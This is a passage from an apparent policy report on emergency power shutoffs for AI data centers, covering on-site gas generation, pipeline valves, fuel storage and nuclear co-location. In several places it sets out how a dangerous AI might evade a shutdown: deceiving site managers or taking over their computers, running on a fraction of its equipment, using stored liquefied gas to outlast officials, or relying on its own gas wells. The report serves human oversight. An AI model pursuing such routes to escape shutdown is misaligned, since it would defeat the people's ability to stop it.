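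A hand-operated breaker avoids that difficulty, but it needs a trained person nearby and some protection against being closed again. For example, two organizations could each hold a key, so an AI would have to persuade or trick both to get its power back.

Drills would show whether any of this works. The British clauses would make emergency exercises a legal duty, and the Texas rules already require large new sites to have working shutoff equipment. A first drill could test only the chain of command, by sending an authenticated order to a data center at night and timing how long the operator takes to confirm it. A later one could cut all power to a single building, including backup from its generators and batteries. Owners would probably resist, given Crusoe's warning about broken servers, but a developer could schedule the test for the end of a training run, when it has just saved its work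 and would lose very little.

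## Does generating power on site remove the check?

A utility can cut off only the power it supplies. Many AI companies now generate their own, usually by burning natural gas beside the data center, so that they don't have to wait years for a grid connection. Control over that power then passes from the utility to the people who run the generators. The AI still needs those people, and its power supply may be less reliable than the grid.

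### A bridge, a supplement or an island

Engineers call this behind-the-meter generation, because the electricity comes from the customer's side of the utility meter. Some developers build a power plant only as a bridge until the grid connection arrives. *Bypassing the Grid*, a report by Thomas for the research company Cleanview, describes Meta's data center in El Paso, which will run on 813 small gas generators for its first five years. When the utility's line is ready, generators like these often become backup. The utility can then cut the site's grid power, but this may achieve little, because the site's own plant has already carried its full load and a gas pipeline does not run out after 12 or 48 hours as a diesel tank does.

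Other sites use their own generators to supplement the grid. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) compares several ways to supply a 1,000-megawatt data center. Cutting the grid connection removes three-quarters of the center's power if it has 250 megawatts of its own generating capacity, but might not shut down any chips if it has 1,200 megawatts and can import only 250 from the grid.

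A sudden cut could do more damage than these figures suggest, because generators producing 250 megawatts would face a 1,000-megawatt load. Their protection systems would shut them down unless the site cut its load by 750 megawatts almost instantly. But the operator could restart them afterwards with a smaller load, and 250 megawatts is more than enough for an AI that needs 100.

A permanent island has no working grid connection. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is designed to run 1.4 gigawatts of computing on more than 500 gas engines. A utility has nothing to disconnect there. But officials who managed to stop the engines would not risk a surge on the public grid.

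### The machines

Aeroderivative turbines are aircraft engines adapted to drive generators. Reciprocating engines have pistons, like truck engines. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

| Machine | Size of one unit | Time to full power | Fuel energy turned into electricity | Major maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbine | About 400 megawatts | Half an hour alone, up to several hours with a steam turbine | About 40 percent alone, 60 with a steam turbine | Every 25,000 to 32,000 running hours |
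| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 115 megawatts | 5 to 8 minutes | 35 to 43 percent | Every 25,000 hours, with a full overhaul at about 50,000 |
| Reciprocating engine | 0.5 to 20 megawatts | Seconds to several minutes | 35 to 50 percent | Top of the engine at about 20,000 hours, full overhaul at 60,000 to 80,000 |
| Fuel cell | About 0.3 megawatts | Many hours from cold | 50 to 60 percent | New cells about every five years |

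The turbine and engine sizes, the aeroderivative start time and the engine overhaul intervals come from Holbrook and colleagues. The other figures are typical engineering values, and individual models vary.

Large gas turbines paired with steam turbines waste the least fuel, but some customers have to wait until the early 2030s for one. Thomas found only one on-site project that planned to use this combination. *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026) cites Cleanview data showing that around 46 percent of off-grid data centers plan to use gas turbines without steam turbines, and about 34 percent plan to use engines.

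Using smaller machines could make a site harder for people to stop. With hundreds of engines, no single failure matters much. Some Caterpillar engines can also start in under 10 seconds with no outside power, so a crew would have to lock them off, as with backup generators.

### What the counts measure

Published counts of on-site generation for data centers range from 2 gigawatts to 189, mainly because they cover different stages of construction.

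The largest figures for on-site power are for planned projects. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported that the research firm BloombergNEF had found about 114 gigawatts of on-site gas power planned worldwide and only 2 operating. Almost 90 percent of the projects were in the United States. By August, BloombergNEF was tracking 126 gigawatts across 22 American states, but Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, cautioned that some of the projects were unlikely to be built. In July, BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) identified target dates for only 56 percent of announced capacity.

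Cleanview's June report covered 59 American data centers with about 90 gigawatts of planned generation. Sixty percent of that capacity was only announced or in early planning, and about 2 gigawatts was running. *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports newer Cleanview figures of more than 115 gigawatts planned, 15.8 under construction and 4.9 operating.

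Some of the apparent growth in construction may come from a change of method. Cleanview's June table showed 1.1 gigawatts under construction, which would make the increase about fourteenfold. But in October, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) described the increase as roughly fourfold and announced a new tracking system that follows each generating unit. An independent count in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos) supports the newer figure. It found 16.9 gigawatts under construction, out of 189 gigawatts of American gas plants in development to power data centers directly.

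Holbrook and colleagues instead count binding equipment orders, of which they track 75 gigawatts. They expect on-site plants to power about 3 gigawatts of American computing hardware by the end of 2026. That figure is compatible with 4.9 gigawatts of operating generators, since a site also needs power for cooling and spare generators for breakdowns.

Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, an analysis of the risks for investors, tracks only 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. It includes a campus only if on-site generation is the main supply, and most of the 12 are not yet running. Haubert (2026), in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, presents a forecast by the data company Enverus that on-site plants will supply 22.5 gigawatts of new data center demand from 2026 to 2030, or about 36 percent of the capacity that American data centers will add in those years. This figure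 measures the demand the plants will serve, which is smaller than their capacity.

Many of the announced plants will never be built. Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas-fired power projects* cites Thomas's estimate that around 30 percent of proposed American gas projects have historically gone into operation. At that rate, 115 gigawatts of plans would produce about 35 gigawatts of working plants. Most data centers would still use the grid, but a dangerous AI needs only one suitable site off the grid.

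### Memphis, Abilene and Sterling

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, made on-site power famous. In June 2024 it began bringing gas generators on trailers to its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, and it had the first chips running by early September. Colossus 1 has since connected to the grid, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, so its on-site plant served as a bridge.

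Its successor, Colossus 2, gets power from Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi. Records that Occam Edge obtained for its July 2026 analysis showed 60 rented turbines there, with a combined capacity of 1,445 megawatts. A permanent plant of 41 turbines was under construction around them. The rented turbines had no air permits, because Mississippi exempted portable units for their first 12 months on a site.

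The NAACP, a civil rights organization, is challenging this in court. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that on October 30 a federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit. A court could eventually order such turbines to stop, so environmental law gives outsiders some control even where the utility has none. But legal action is far too slow for an emergency. The ruling came almost 15 months after the first rented turbines arrived in August 2025, and it only let the case continue.

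The federal government had asked the court to block the lawsuit, and xAI told an appeals court that the military relied on its Grok model for targeting. If officials come to depend on an AI system for defense, they will hesitate to cut its power, regardless of who controls the supply.

The outages at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, are weak evidence about on-site power because the accounts cited here do not show that the campus's turbines caused them. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the campus went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* attributes a multi-day shutdown of several buildings to winter weather, which disrupted their liquid cooling. The campus also uses the Texas grid, and Cleanview's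 *Stargate Abilene* dates the completion of its 360 megawatts of on-site turbines to January 2026.

A smaller site in Sterling, Virginia, is a clearer case. Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* describes a data center with no grid connection, 96 megawatts of computing capacity and eight gas turbines of 16.5 megawatts each. In July 2026 a failure knocked the turbines offline, and the site ran on diesel generators for almost 24 hours. Its 40 main diesel units can together supply 110 megawatts.

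A data center with no grid connection lost its entire main power plant but still had power from its generators. A neighbor who left home because of the generators' noise and fumes complained to the state. According to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center’s Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*, the head of Virginia's environmental regulator replied that it had no authority to stop the generators in such an emergency.

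### How much spare capacity an island needs

Suppose an isolated campus draws 500 megawatts, cooling included, and each of its turbines can produce 50. Ten turbines would be just enough. To keep running with one in maintenance and another broken, the campus needs 12:

500 ÷ 50 + 1 + 1 = 12 turbines, or 600 megawatts of capacity

With 250-megawatt turbines, the same rule would require four, for a total capacity of twice the load. Small engines need less spare capacity, although more of them will be out of service at once. If each engine produced 5 megawatts and a tenth were unavailable at any time, the campus would need 112 engines, for a total capacity 12 percent above the load. Enverus estimates that sites need about 10 percent extra capacity with engines or fuel cells and about 50 percent extra with large turbines.

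Hot weather increases the number of turbines needed. Manufacturers rate turbines' output at 59 degrees Fahrenheit, and Occam Edge estimates that aeroderivative turbines lose roughly a quarter of it on a 113-degree afternoon. A 50-megawatt turbine would then produce 37.5 megawatts, so the campus would need 14 turbines to carry the load, plus two spares, for a total of 16.

Even in mild weather, 12 turbines would not guarantee full power. Occam Edge puts the time a turbine is out of service because of a fault at 3 to 5 percent. At 4 percent, if faults are unrelated and one turbine is in maintenance, at least two of the other 11 would be out at once about 7 percent of the time. The campus would then have to turn off at least a tenth of its load. Spare turbines also don't help when shared equipment fails, such as the gas line, the control system or the main switchgear.

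The campus also has to keep running when a turbine fails. If ten 50-megawatt turbines are running at full output and one fails, the site instantly loses a tenth of its supply. PJM's grid was carrying nearly 100,000 megawatts during the July disturbance in Virginia, so losing the same turbine there would have removed about 0.05 percent. If the campus has a spare turbine that takes 8 minutes to start, a battery could cover the gap with about 6.7 megawatt-hours.

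AI makes this harder because its power use fluctuates so much. At Colossus 1 the load jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, and swings like these can wear out a generator's shaft. xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to absorb them. An isolated site also has to supply enough current during a short circuit for its breakers to detect the fault and open, and batteries and fuel cells are poor at supplying that current.

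Isolated power systems can still be reliable. When the Hawaiian island of Kauai lost a plant carrying 60 percent of its load, batteries responded within 50 milliseconds, so the utility had to cut off less than 4 percent of customer demand. But about two years later, the loss of generation at a single station blacked out the whole island. Holbrook and colleagues have seen data center projects that plan for 99 or 99.9 percent availability while isolated, which would allow about 88 or 9 hours without power a year, respectively. They put the average for the American grid at 99.93 percent, or about 6 hours without power a year.

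These figures are for a commercial site whose operator wants to run every chip. An AI that needed only 100 megawatts could run on two of the 12 turbines and keep the other ten as spares. An isolated campus that can't reliably power all its chips could therefore still power a small share of them for a long time.

### Who has the switch now

The people who run an on-site plant can shut it down, perhaps faster than a utility could, and they don't always work for the AI company. Some developers buy electricity from specialist firms such as VoltaGrid, which own and run the generators under long-term contracts. Bloom Energy, the main supplier of fuel cells for data centers, does most of the maintenance on its own equipment. Officials who could not persuade a data center's operator to shut down might persuade the firm that runs its power plant, though such firms often promise a certain amount of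 uptime in their contracts.

Stopping the generators would be expensive. Occam Edge calculates that Anthropic pays an average of about $41 million a day for capacity at Colossus 1 and 2. The plant's employees might also worry about losing their jobs if they stopped the generators over a false alarm.

The more serious loss is the power cut's independence from the data center's managers. A utility's breaker is outside the site and controlled by a different organization with its own staff and software. An AI that has deceived the managers, or taken over their computers, still has to stop that organization from cutting the power. At a site that runs without the grid, the same managers may also run the power supply, and a software controller coordinates the generators and batteries. One successful deception could then disable both the ordinary shutdown and the power cut. A manual fuel valve would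 restore some independence if someone outside the managers' chain of command could reach it.

Generating power on site reduces AI's dependence on human upkeep much less. A site that is permanently off the grid needs operators every day, as well as mechanics, electricians and spare parts. If OpenAI's Shackelford County campus has 500 engines that each run 8,000 hours a year, and they follow Caterpillar's 20,000-hour schedule, mechanics will have to rebuild the tops of about 200 engines a year, or four a week. With grid power, much of this work would be spread among distant power plants. With on-site power, the workers are at or near the data center, so a small group could stop a large AI by refusing to work.

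But an AI that cut its own power use could run much longer on the same equipment. Twenty-four engines of 4.25 megawatts each would supply 102 megawatts, and five hundred engines are enough for 20 such groups. If each group ran for 2,000 hours before it needed new oil and spark plugs, the AI could use them in turn for about four and a half years with no servicing. This estimate is optimistic, because idle engines deteriorate and the transformers and cooling pumps would also need attention. The engines would also need a constant supply of gas from pipelines that people keep running.

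## Who controls the gas that on-site generators burn?

A data center that makes its own electricity from gas still depends on outsiders for fuel. The gas usually arrives about as fast as the generators burn it, so closing the right valve would stop them within hours. The companies that control those valves can act quickly, but they have little legal authority to cut off a customer because of what its computers are doing.

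### From the well to the generator

Gas comes out of a well mixed with water, heavier hydrocarbons and other impurities. Small gathering lines take it to a processing plant, which removes most of these impurities. Compressor stations then push the gas along a transmission pipeline, restoring pressure lost to friction. Britain's 7,600-kilometer transmission network has compressors at 24 points, according to UKERC.

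Near the data center, the gas leaves the main pipeline through a branch called a lateral. At the end of the lateral, a station meters the gas and lowers its pressure to a level the generators can take.

Some gas sits in underground storage for months before delivery. The EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, counts about 120 operators running nearly 400 underground storage sites in the lower 48 states. These operators often don't own the gas they store, and interstate pipeline companies don't own the gas they carry. So persuading one seller to stop supplying a data center would achieve little, because the data center could buy from another seller and receive the gas through the same pipe.

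### Line pack and delivery contracts

Unlike a power line, a gas pipeline stores some of what it carries. The gas held under pressure inside the pipe is called line pack. Operators let the pressure rise when customers use little gas and fall when they use more. Only part of the line pack is usable, because gas will not reach customers properly if the pressure drops too low.

Engineers designed American pipelines for steady flows, with enough line pack (gas stored under pressure in the pipe) to cover ordinary morning and evening peaks, according to the National Petroleum Council (2025), which advises the US Energy Secretary. Customers schedule their deliveries in advance and usually have to take equal amounts each hour. In an example from INGAA (2024), the pipeline companies' trade association, a customer that needs 240 dekatherms in a day would take about 10 an hour. A dekatherm is a million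 British thermal units (Btu), the energy in roughly 960 cubic feet of gas. Because AI data centers run day and night, they suit this arrangement better than many power plants do.

A firm contract guarantees the customer space in the pipeline except in extraordinary circumstances. INGAA found that interstate pipelines delivered 99.79 percent of their firm commitments to customers' main delivery points. An interruptible contract is cheaper, but the pipeline company can reduce or suspend deliveries when space runs short. An operator that wants its data center to run constantly has good reason to pay for firm service.

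Most gas-fired sites store little fuel, partly because of that reliability and partly because gas is bulky. A gallon of diesel contains as much energy as about 130 cubic feet of gas at ordinary pressure, so storing gas on site requires high-pressure tanks or equipment that chills it into a liquid.

### How much gas a gigawatt needs

A typical on-site plant burns about 9,000 Btu of gas for each kilowatt-hour it generates. A site that draws 1 gigawatt uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day:

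24 million kilowatt-hours × 9,000 Btu = 216 billion Btu, or about 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day

Holbrook and colleagues give a similar figure for a campus in Texas. They estimate that 0.15 billion cubic feet of gas a day would run about 750 megawatts of engines.

The gigawatt site would use about a sixth of the capacity of a large pipeline such as the South Mississippi, which Energy Transfer decided in November to build. That pipeline will be able to carry about 1.2 billion cubic feet a day, based on figures in Enerdata's *Energy Transfer greenlights 12.4 bcm/year South Mississippi pipeline in the US* (2026).

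Line pack would not last long at this rate. A mile of pipe 36 inches across has a volume of about 37,000 cubic feet. Letting the pressure fall by 200 pounds per square inch, or 13.6 atmospheres, releases about 13.6 times that volume, or roughly half a million cubic feet of gas per mile. The table shows how long different stores would last if no new gas entered the pipe and nobody else drew gas from it.

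| Store of gas | Usable gas | At 1 gigawatt | At 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17-mile lateral | 8.6 million cubic feet | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 100 miles of pipeline | 51 million cubic feet | 6 hours | 2.4 days |
| 1 million gallons of liquefied gas | 83 million cubic feet | 9.5 hours | 4 days |
| Utility-sized tank of liquefied gas | 1 billion cubic feet | 5 days | 7 weeks |

How long the generators keep running therefore depends on which valve people close. Closing the last valve before the generators will stop the engines almost at once. If people instead close a valve where a 17-mile lateral leaves the main pipeline, an AI that needs only 100 megawatts could keep running for about 10 hours on the gas left in the lateral.

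### The pipeline deals of 2026

In the spring of 2026, gas companies announced many deals to supply generators at data centers. DiChristopher and Staines (2026) reported the volumes for several of them. The last column converts each volume to electricity at 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

| Supplier | Customer | Gas per day | Power it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Transfer | Nexus Hubbard campus, Texas | 150 million cubic feet | 720 megawatts |
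| Williams | A large data center in the Northeast | 164 million cubic feet | 790 megawatts, for backup |
| UGI | Prime Data Centers, Pennsylvania | Over 96 million cubic feet within three to five years | Over 460 megawatts |
| One Gas | A data center in Oklahoma | 20 million cubic feet | 96 megawatts |

The Williams contract lasts 13 years and will let the customer replace diesel backup with gas. Williams argues that line pack, the gas already held under pressure in the pipeline, makes separate storage unnecessary. The switch should make a power cut easier to enforce, because a data center that gives up its diesel tanks has no fuel of its own and depends on the pipeline.

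Outsiders have less control when a data center developer builds its own pipeline. Holbrook and colleagues report that this is increasingly common in Texas, since a line within the state needs approval mainly from the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas. Crusoe applied on its own to build a 16-inch line to a power plant at Abilene. At a site like that, the developer may control every valve on its line, and the nearest valve controlled by an independent company may be where that line joins a larger pipeline.

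Some new pipelines also serve several data centers. Williams has finished the first phase of its Aristotle pipeline in Ohio, which will supply several on-site power plants and has spare capacity for more. Closing the main line would stop all of the plants, so officials who wanted to stop only one would need to find its branch.

### New Mexico's refusal

Project Jupiter is a 2.5-gigawatt campus under construction in southern New Mexico, where Oracle plans to run AI for OpenAI. The 17-mile Green Chile pipeline would supply gas to its fuel cells. On July 14, 2026, the state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused for the second time to let the pipeline cross 0.6 miles of state land. She cited the project's greenhouse gas emissions and its use of the state's water, according to the New Mexico State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request*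 (2026).

The pipeline's owner had planned to deliver gas from August 15, but in August it moved the date to February 1, 2027 (The Next Web, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, 2026). Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was also challenging the federal review of the pipeline, arguing that Project Jupiter in its current form "cannot function without the pipeline" (Bowling, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*, 2026).

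A single state official held up the fuel for one of the world's largest planned AI sites by refusing access to about 3 percent of the route. The refusal stopped construction, but it would be a poor model for cutting off a data center that is already running. The commissioner used a landowner's power to turn down a new request, and her two decisions came about four months apart. She cannot shut off the gas once a pipeline is delivering it.

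Meanwhile, federal officials were trying to speed up pipeline approvals. The Bureau of Land Management, which controls most of the route, cut its environmental review from a year to 14 days (KANW, 2026). In October, FERC proposed making approvals easier for pipelines in general (Howland, 2026).

Oracle was considering trucking gas to Project Jupiter, according to Gentin (2026), in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*. It had already supplied a data center near Salt Lake City this way for more than a year. Trucked gas costs about four times as much as gas at a major trading hub, and a large trailer holds enough to generate 100 megawatts for roughly 40 minutes, according to Stan (2026), in *Oracle moves gas by trucks to keep its AI data centres*. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would need 36 trailers a day, and a gigawatt site would need one every four minutes.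 The trailers fill up from an ordinary pipeline, often hours away, so the site can operate without the missing lateral pipeline, but it also depends on drivers and loading-station operators.

### The Texas freeze of February 2021

Much of the gas industry that supplies on-site generators needs electricity. Wells use it for pumps and controls, processing plants use a lot of it, and some pipeline compressors have electric motors, although others burn gas from the pipeline.

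The gas and electricity systems failed together in Texas in February 2021. The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that wells began to freeze or lose power on February 7, before the main storms arrived. According to a FERC presentation of the findings, gas production between February 8 and 17 was 28 percent below the January average across the lower 48 states and 70.1 percent below it in Texas. Over two days, the Texas grid lost about 34,000 of its 68,871 megawatts of available generating capacity, S&P Global (2021) reported. Frozen equipment at the power plants caused many of these losses. Fuel problems caused others, and 87 percent of those involved natural gas.

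ERCOT ordered 20,000 megawatts of rolling blackouts to keep the grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to Urgent Communications' *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

The inquiry attributed 43.3 percent of the fall in gas production to freezing temperatures and weather. FERC reported that power losses at wells, gathering lines and other gas facilities accounted for another 21.5 percent. Some of those facilities may have lost power because of fallen lines and others because of the rolling blackouts, so cutting off customers to save the grid may have deprived power plants of more gas. The cold reduced gas production about twice as much as the power losses did, which makes it hard to judge from this freeze what a blackout alone would do.

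The freeze still matters for off-grid AI because even when a data center has no grid connection, its fuel supply may depend on the grid. If an AI let the grid collapse, its own generators could run short of gas soon afterwards. A firm contract would not fully protect it, because the contract reserves space in the pipeline but doesn't guarantee that anyone will have gas to put there.

A government that blacked out a whole region to stop an AI would also cut off some of the gas that hospitals and homes rely on, and the AI might have more fuel on site than those hospitals and homes do.

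### Who can close the valve

Pipeline controllers watch pressures and flows from a central room and can quickly close many valves remotely. Colonial Pipeline's chief executive told Congress that the company shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline in about 15 minutes in May 2021, after criminals had locked some of its computers. Colonial carries gasoline and other liquid fuels, but gas controllers use similar equipment. Federal safety rules require operators of many newer gas pipelines to close the valves around a rupture within 30 minutes of identifying it.

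Workers can also close a valve by hand. This takes minutes once they arrive, and they can lock the valve shut so that software cannot reopen it. Many valves are outside the data center's fence, so they would not need the owner's cooperation.

The authority to do this is much less clear. A pipeline company can shut a line that is leaking or unsafe, and it can suspend interruptible service under the terms FERC has approved. But INGAA says that neither FERC nor an interstate pipeline company may favor or disfavor a customer based on how it plans to use the gas. Even in extreme weather, a company can't set aside its contracts to save space for uses it considers critical. If a controller cut off a paying customer with a firm contract because the customer's AI seemed dangerous, the pipeline company could face a large lawsuit.

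Regulators' emergency powers over gas have limits similar to those in electricity law. The federal pipeline safety agency can order an immediate shutdown when a pipeline creates an imminent hazard, but an AI supplied by a safe pipeline is a different kind of hazard. Under the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, the President can declare a gas supply emergency and redirect gas to homes, hospitals and other high-priority users, but only if a severe shortage exists or is imminent. A court could order a pipeline company to stop deliveries, with the same delays as an order to a utility.

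The effect on other customers depends on which valve is closed. If it is on a lateral that serves one data center, everyone else keeps their gas, and the pressure in the main line probably rises slightly. Closing the main line could cut off towns and power plants farther along it. The National Petroleum Council warns that restoring gas to homes is slower and more costly than restoring electricity. Crews usually have to visit each building to shut off the gas, then return to relight the appliances safely.

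When a data center makes its own electricity, officials can no longer rely on an independent utility to cut its power. They could instead have the pipeline company close the lateral, the pipe that branches off to the site. That company is usually separate from the data center's managers, so this restores some of the lost independence. But the site might then switch to diesel or the grid, and officials would have to cut those off too.

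### Ways round a closed valve

The simplest precaution against a gas cutoff is a second pipeline. Holbrook and colleagues note that one pipeline is often not enough to make a site reliable, and they list independent gas feeds, stored liquefied gas and dual-fuel generators as possible backups. If the second feed comes from a different company, officials who want to cut off the gas need controllers at both companies to act.

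A dual-fuel generator can burn diesel when the gas supply stops. Many turbines can do this, but the fuel cells planned for Project Jupiter cannot, and neither can ordinary spark-ignition gas engines like those at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County. Burning diesel also creates the same storage and delivery problems that backup generators have.

Liquefied gas takes up about 1/600 of the space of ordinary gas, but the site has to keep it at about −260 degrees Fahrenheit. A utility-sized tank would run the whole gigawatt site for only five days, but it would run a 100-megawatt AI for about seven weeks, which might be enough to outlast a hesitant government. Such a tank is large, expensive and visible from the air, so inspectors could at least find it.

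A data center with gas wells beside it would not need an outside pipeline. Many of the planned sites are in gas-producing regions such as the Marcellus Shale in the Appalachians, according to DiChristopher and Staines. If a new well there produces 10 million cubic feet a day and its output falls by 60 percent in the first year, a gigawatt site would need 21 wells at first and about a dozen more after a year. It would therefore depend on drilling crews as well as mechanics, and it would need its own equipment to clean the gas.

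An AI that needed 100 megawatts would need far fewer wells. Six such wells would still produce enough gas after a year, with no new drilling. No pipeline company could cut off the gas, so officials would have to enter the site and shut the wells by hand.

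## Do nuclear plants beside data centers remove the check?

A large nuclear reactor usually runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings on uranium already inside it, so an AI running on nuclear power would depend less on fuel suppliers than one running on gas or diesel. But reactors need large, specialized staffs, and the biggest deals between nuclear plants and AI companies send the power through the public grid, where a utility can still disconnect the data center.

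### Two years of fuel

The Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which supplies Amazon, has two reactors of 1,260 megawatts each. Its majority owner, Talen Energy (2026), refuels one of them each spring, so each goes about two years between refuelings. In 2026, crews worked on Unit 1 from March 23 to May 4.

An AI that needed only 100 megawatts could make the fuel last longer, because a reactor uses fuel roughly in proportion to the heat it produces. Fuel that lasts two years at full power would last about eight at a quarter of full power. Blocking fuel deliveries would therefore take too long to help in an emergency.

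A reactor with long-lasting fuel still needs people. The US Navy's newest attack submarines carry enough fuel to last the ship's whole life of more than 30 years, but each has a crew of about 130.

### The people and supplies a reactor needs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has long required a conventional plant with one running reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on every shift. A senior operator has to be in the control room at all times, and a licensed operator has to be at the controls. The NRC also requires at least ten armed guards on duty to respond to an attack. A typical plant employs several hundred people, including mechanics, chemists and radiation specialists, and a refueling can bring in a thousand more.

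An AI might be able to do much of the operators' routine work, since a reactor at steady power needs few adjustments. It could not as easily replace the people who maintain the equipment. One reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey faced an extended outage because of degraded equipment (Howland, 2026, *PSEG Power plans 200-MW nuclear uprate as company eyes data center deals*). Such problems are fairly rare at well-staffed plants. Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, lost only 20 reactor days to outages other than refueling between April and June (Nuclear News, 2026, *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*), or roughly one day for each of its about 20 reactors.

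Reactors also need a lot of cooling water, because they turn only about a third of their heat into electricity. A reactor the size of Susquehanna's can evaporate around 20 million gallons a day in its cooling tower. Someone has to keep the intakes clear. In August 2025 a swarm of jellyfish clogged the filters at Gravelines, on the French coast, and four reactors shut down.

### Why a reactor usually stops when the grid does

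When a reactor at full power loses its grid connection, its generator has almost nothing to supply, and the turbine starts to speed up. Valves cut off steam to the turbine within a fraction of a second to prevent damage. The reactor is still making heat, so the plant has to send the steam elsewhere, usually straight to the condenser, which turns it back into water. Many American plants can divert only part of their full steam flow this way, so their protection systems drop the control rods into the reactor, which stops the chain reaction within seconds.

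The fuel stays hot because radioactive material inside it keeps decaying. A day after shutdown, a reactor the size of Susquehanna's still gives off about 20 megawatts of heat, and most existing plants need electric pumps to remove it. The pumps normally run on grid power, with diesel generators and about a week's fuel as backup. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled the generators and three reactors melted down. Partly because of this danger, American operating licenses typically give a plant that has lost both of its required outside power connections 24 hours to restore one. If it can't, the operators must begin shutting down.

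Some reactors, including many in France, can keep running when the grid fails by cutting their output and powering only their own equipment. In the 2003 blackout, nine American reactors shut down, while several in Ontario kept running at reduced power and reconnected within hours. Such a reactor could in principle also supply a data center next door.

A data center's demand can change faster than a reactor's output. *Why I Don't Buy Data Centers' Claims They Can Leapfrog over Utilities* (Jacobs, 2025) cites utilities' reports of data centers changing their demand by as much as 300 megawatts in 24 seconds. A 1,260-megawatt reactor that can adjust its output by 5 percent a minute could change it by only 25 megawatts in that time. Jacobs concludes that a data center beside a power plant cannot operate without the grid. He is right about existing arrangements, but batteries could fill this gap.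 They would have to deliver up to 275 megawatts, but would need to store only about 11 megawatt-hours because the reactor would catch up in five minutes.

### Amazon at Susquehanna

Susquehanna was the leading example of co-location, in which a data center connects to a power plant on the plant's side of the grid connection. Amazon bought a neighboring campus in 2024, with plans for up to 960 megawatts. The plant supplied the campus directly, under an agreement that allowed 150 megawatts from each reactor.

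According to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024), the existing agreement required Talen to install equipment to stop grid power from reaching the data center, and to disconnect the data center if the plant stopped generating. So when a reactor shut down, the part of the campus it powered lost its main supply. A proposed amendment would also have required Talen to get PJM's permission before using the second reactor as a backup.

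The amendment would have raised the direct supply to 480 megawatts. FERC rejected it 2–1, finding that PJM had not met the "high burden" for departing from its standard terms, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2024). The commission refused again in April 2025, and the companies challenged its decision in court. FERC did not ban co-location, and the original 300 megawatts could continue.

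Talen and Amazon changed the arrangement in June 2025, when they signed a contract for 1,920 megawatts, about three-quarters of the plant's capacity. According to POWER Magazine, the plant will send its output to the grid, and the local utility, PPL, will deliver Amazon's power. The existing 300 megawatts would move to the same system during the spring 2026 refueling. If the companies kept to that schedule, all of Amazon's supply from Susquehanna now passes through the grid.

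The change gives PPL a switch it lacked under the direct connection. It also makes Amazon's supply more reliable, because the data center can keep drawing grid power when a reactor shuts down. FERC's reasons were unrelated to AI safety, and a different ruling might have left a much larger data center directly connected to the reactors.

### Microsoft and the Crane restart

Microsoft's best-known nuclear deal also relies on the grid. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, also in Pennsylvania. The 835-megawatt reactor closed in 2019 for financial reasons. Constellation is restoring it as the Crane Clean Energy Center with the help of a $1 billion federal loan.

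Crane is not yet running. PJM had said Crane couldn't connect until 2031 because the grid needed upgrades. Energy Central reported that in June 2026 FERC let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights from another plant, and Constellation now expects to restart Crane in the second half of 2027. The restart also depends on specialist manufacturers. POWER Magazine reported that Constellation had ordered three main transformers for $35 million, due in 2026.

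Two other large deals from 2025 work similarly. Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois from 2027, and Google agreed to buy most of the power from Duane Arnold, a closed plant in Iowa that its owner hopes to restart by 2029. Neither deal requires a data center beside the reactor, and shutting down either reactor would not stop the buyer's computers.

### The new co-location rules

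Direct connections could still return. In December 2025 FERC found PJM's co-location rules unjust and unreasonable because they were unclear and gave customers too few choices. It ordered PJM to offer four kinds of grid service to co-located data centers:

- full service, for which PJM plans the grid around the data center's needs
- temporary service, which PJM can interrupt, until the upgrades for full service are ready
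- guaranteed service up to an agreed limit
- service up to an agreed limit that PJM can interrupt

FERC settled many of the terms on June 18, 2026, and required PJM to offer the new services to other customers that generate their own power, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

As with other flexible grid service, a data center could stay within these limits without switching off any computers, because the reactor would keep powering them. FERC also declined to decide who has jurisdiction over connecting retail customers in these arrangements, which leaves some doubt about whether federal or state officials could order a disconnection.

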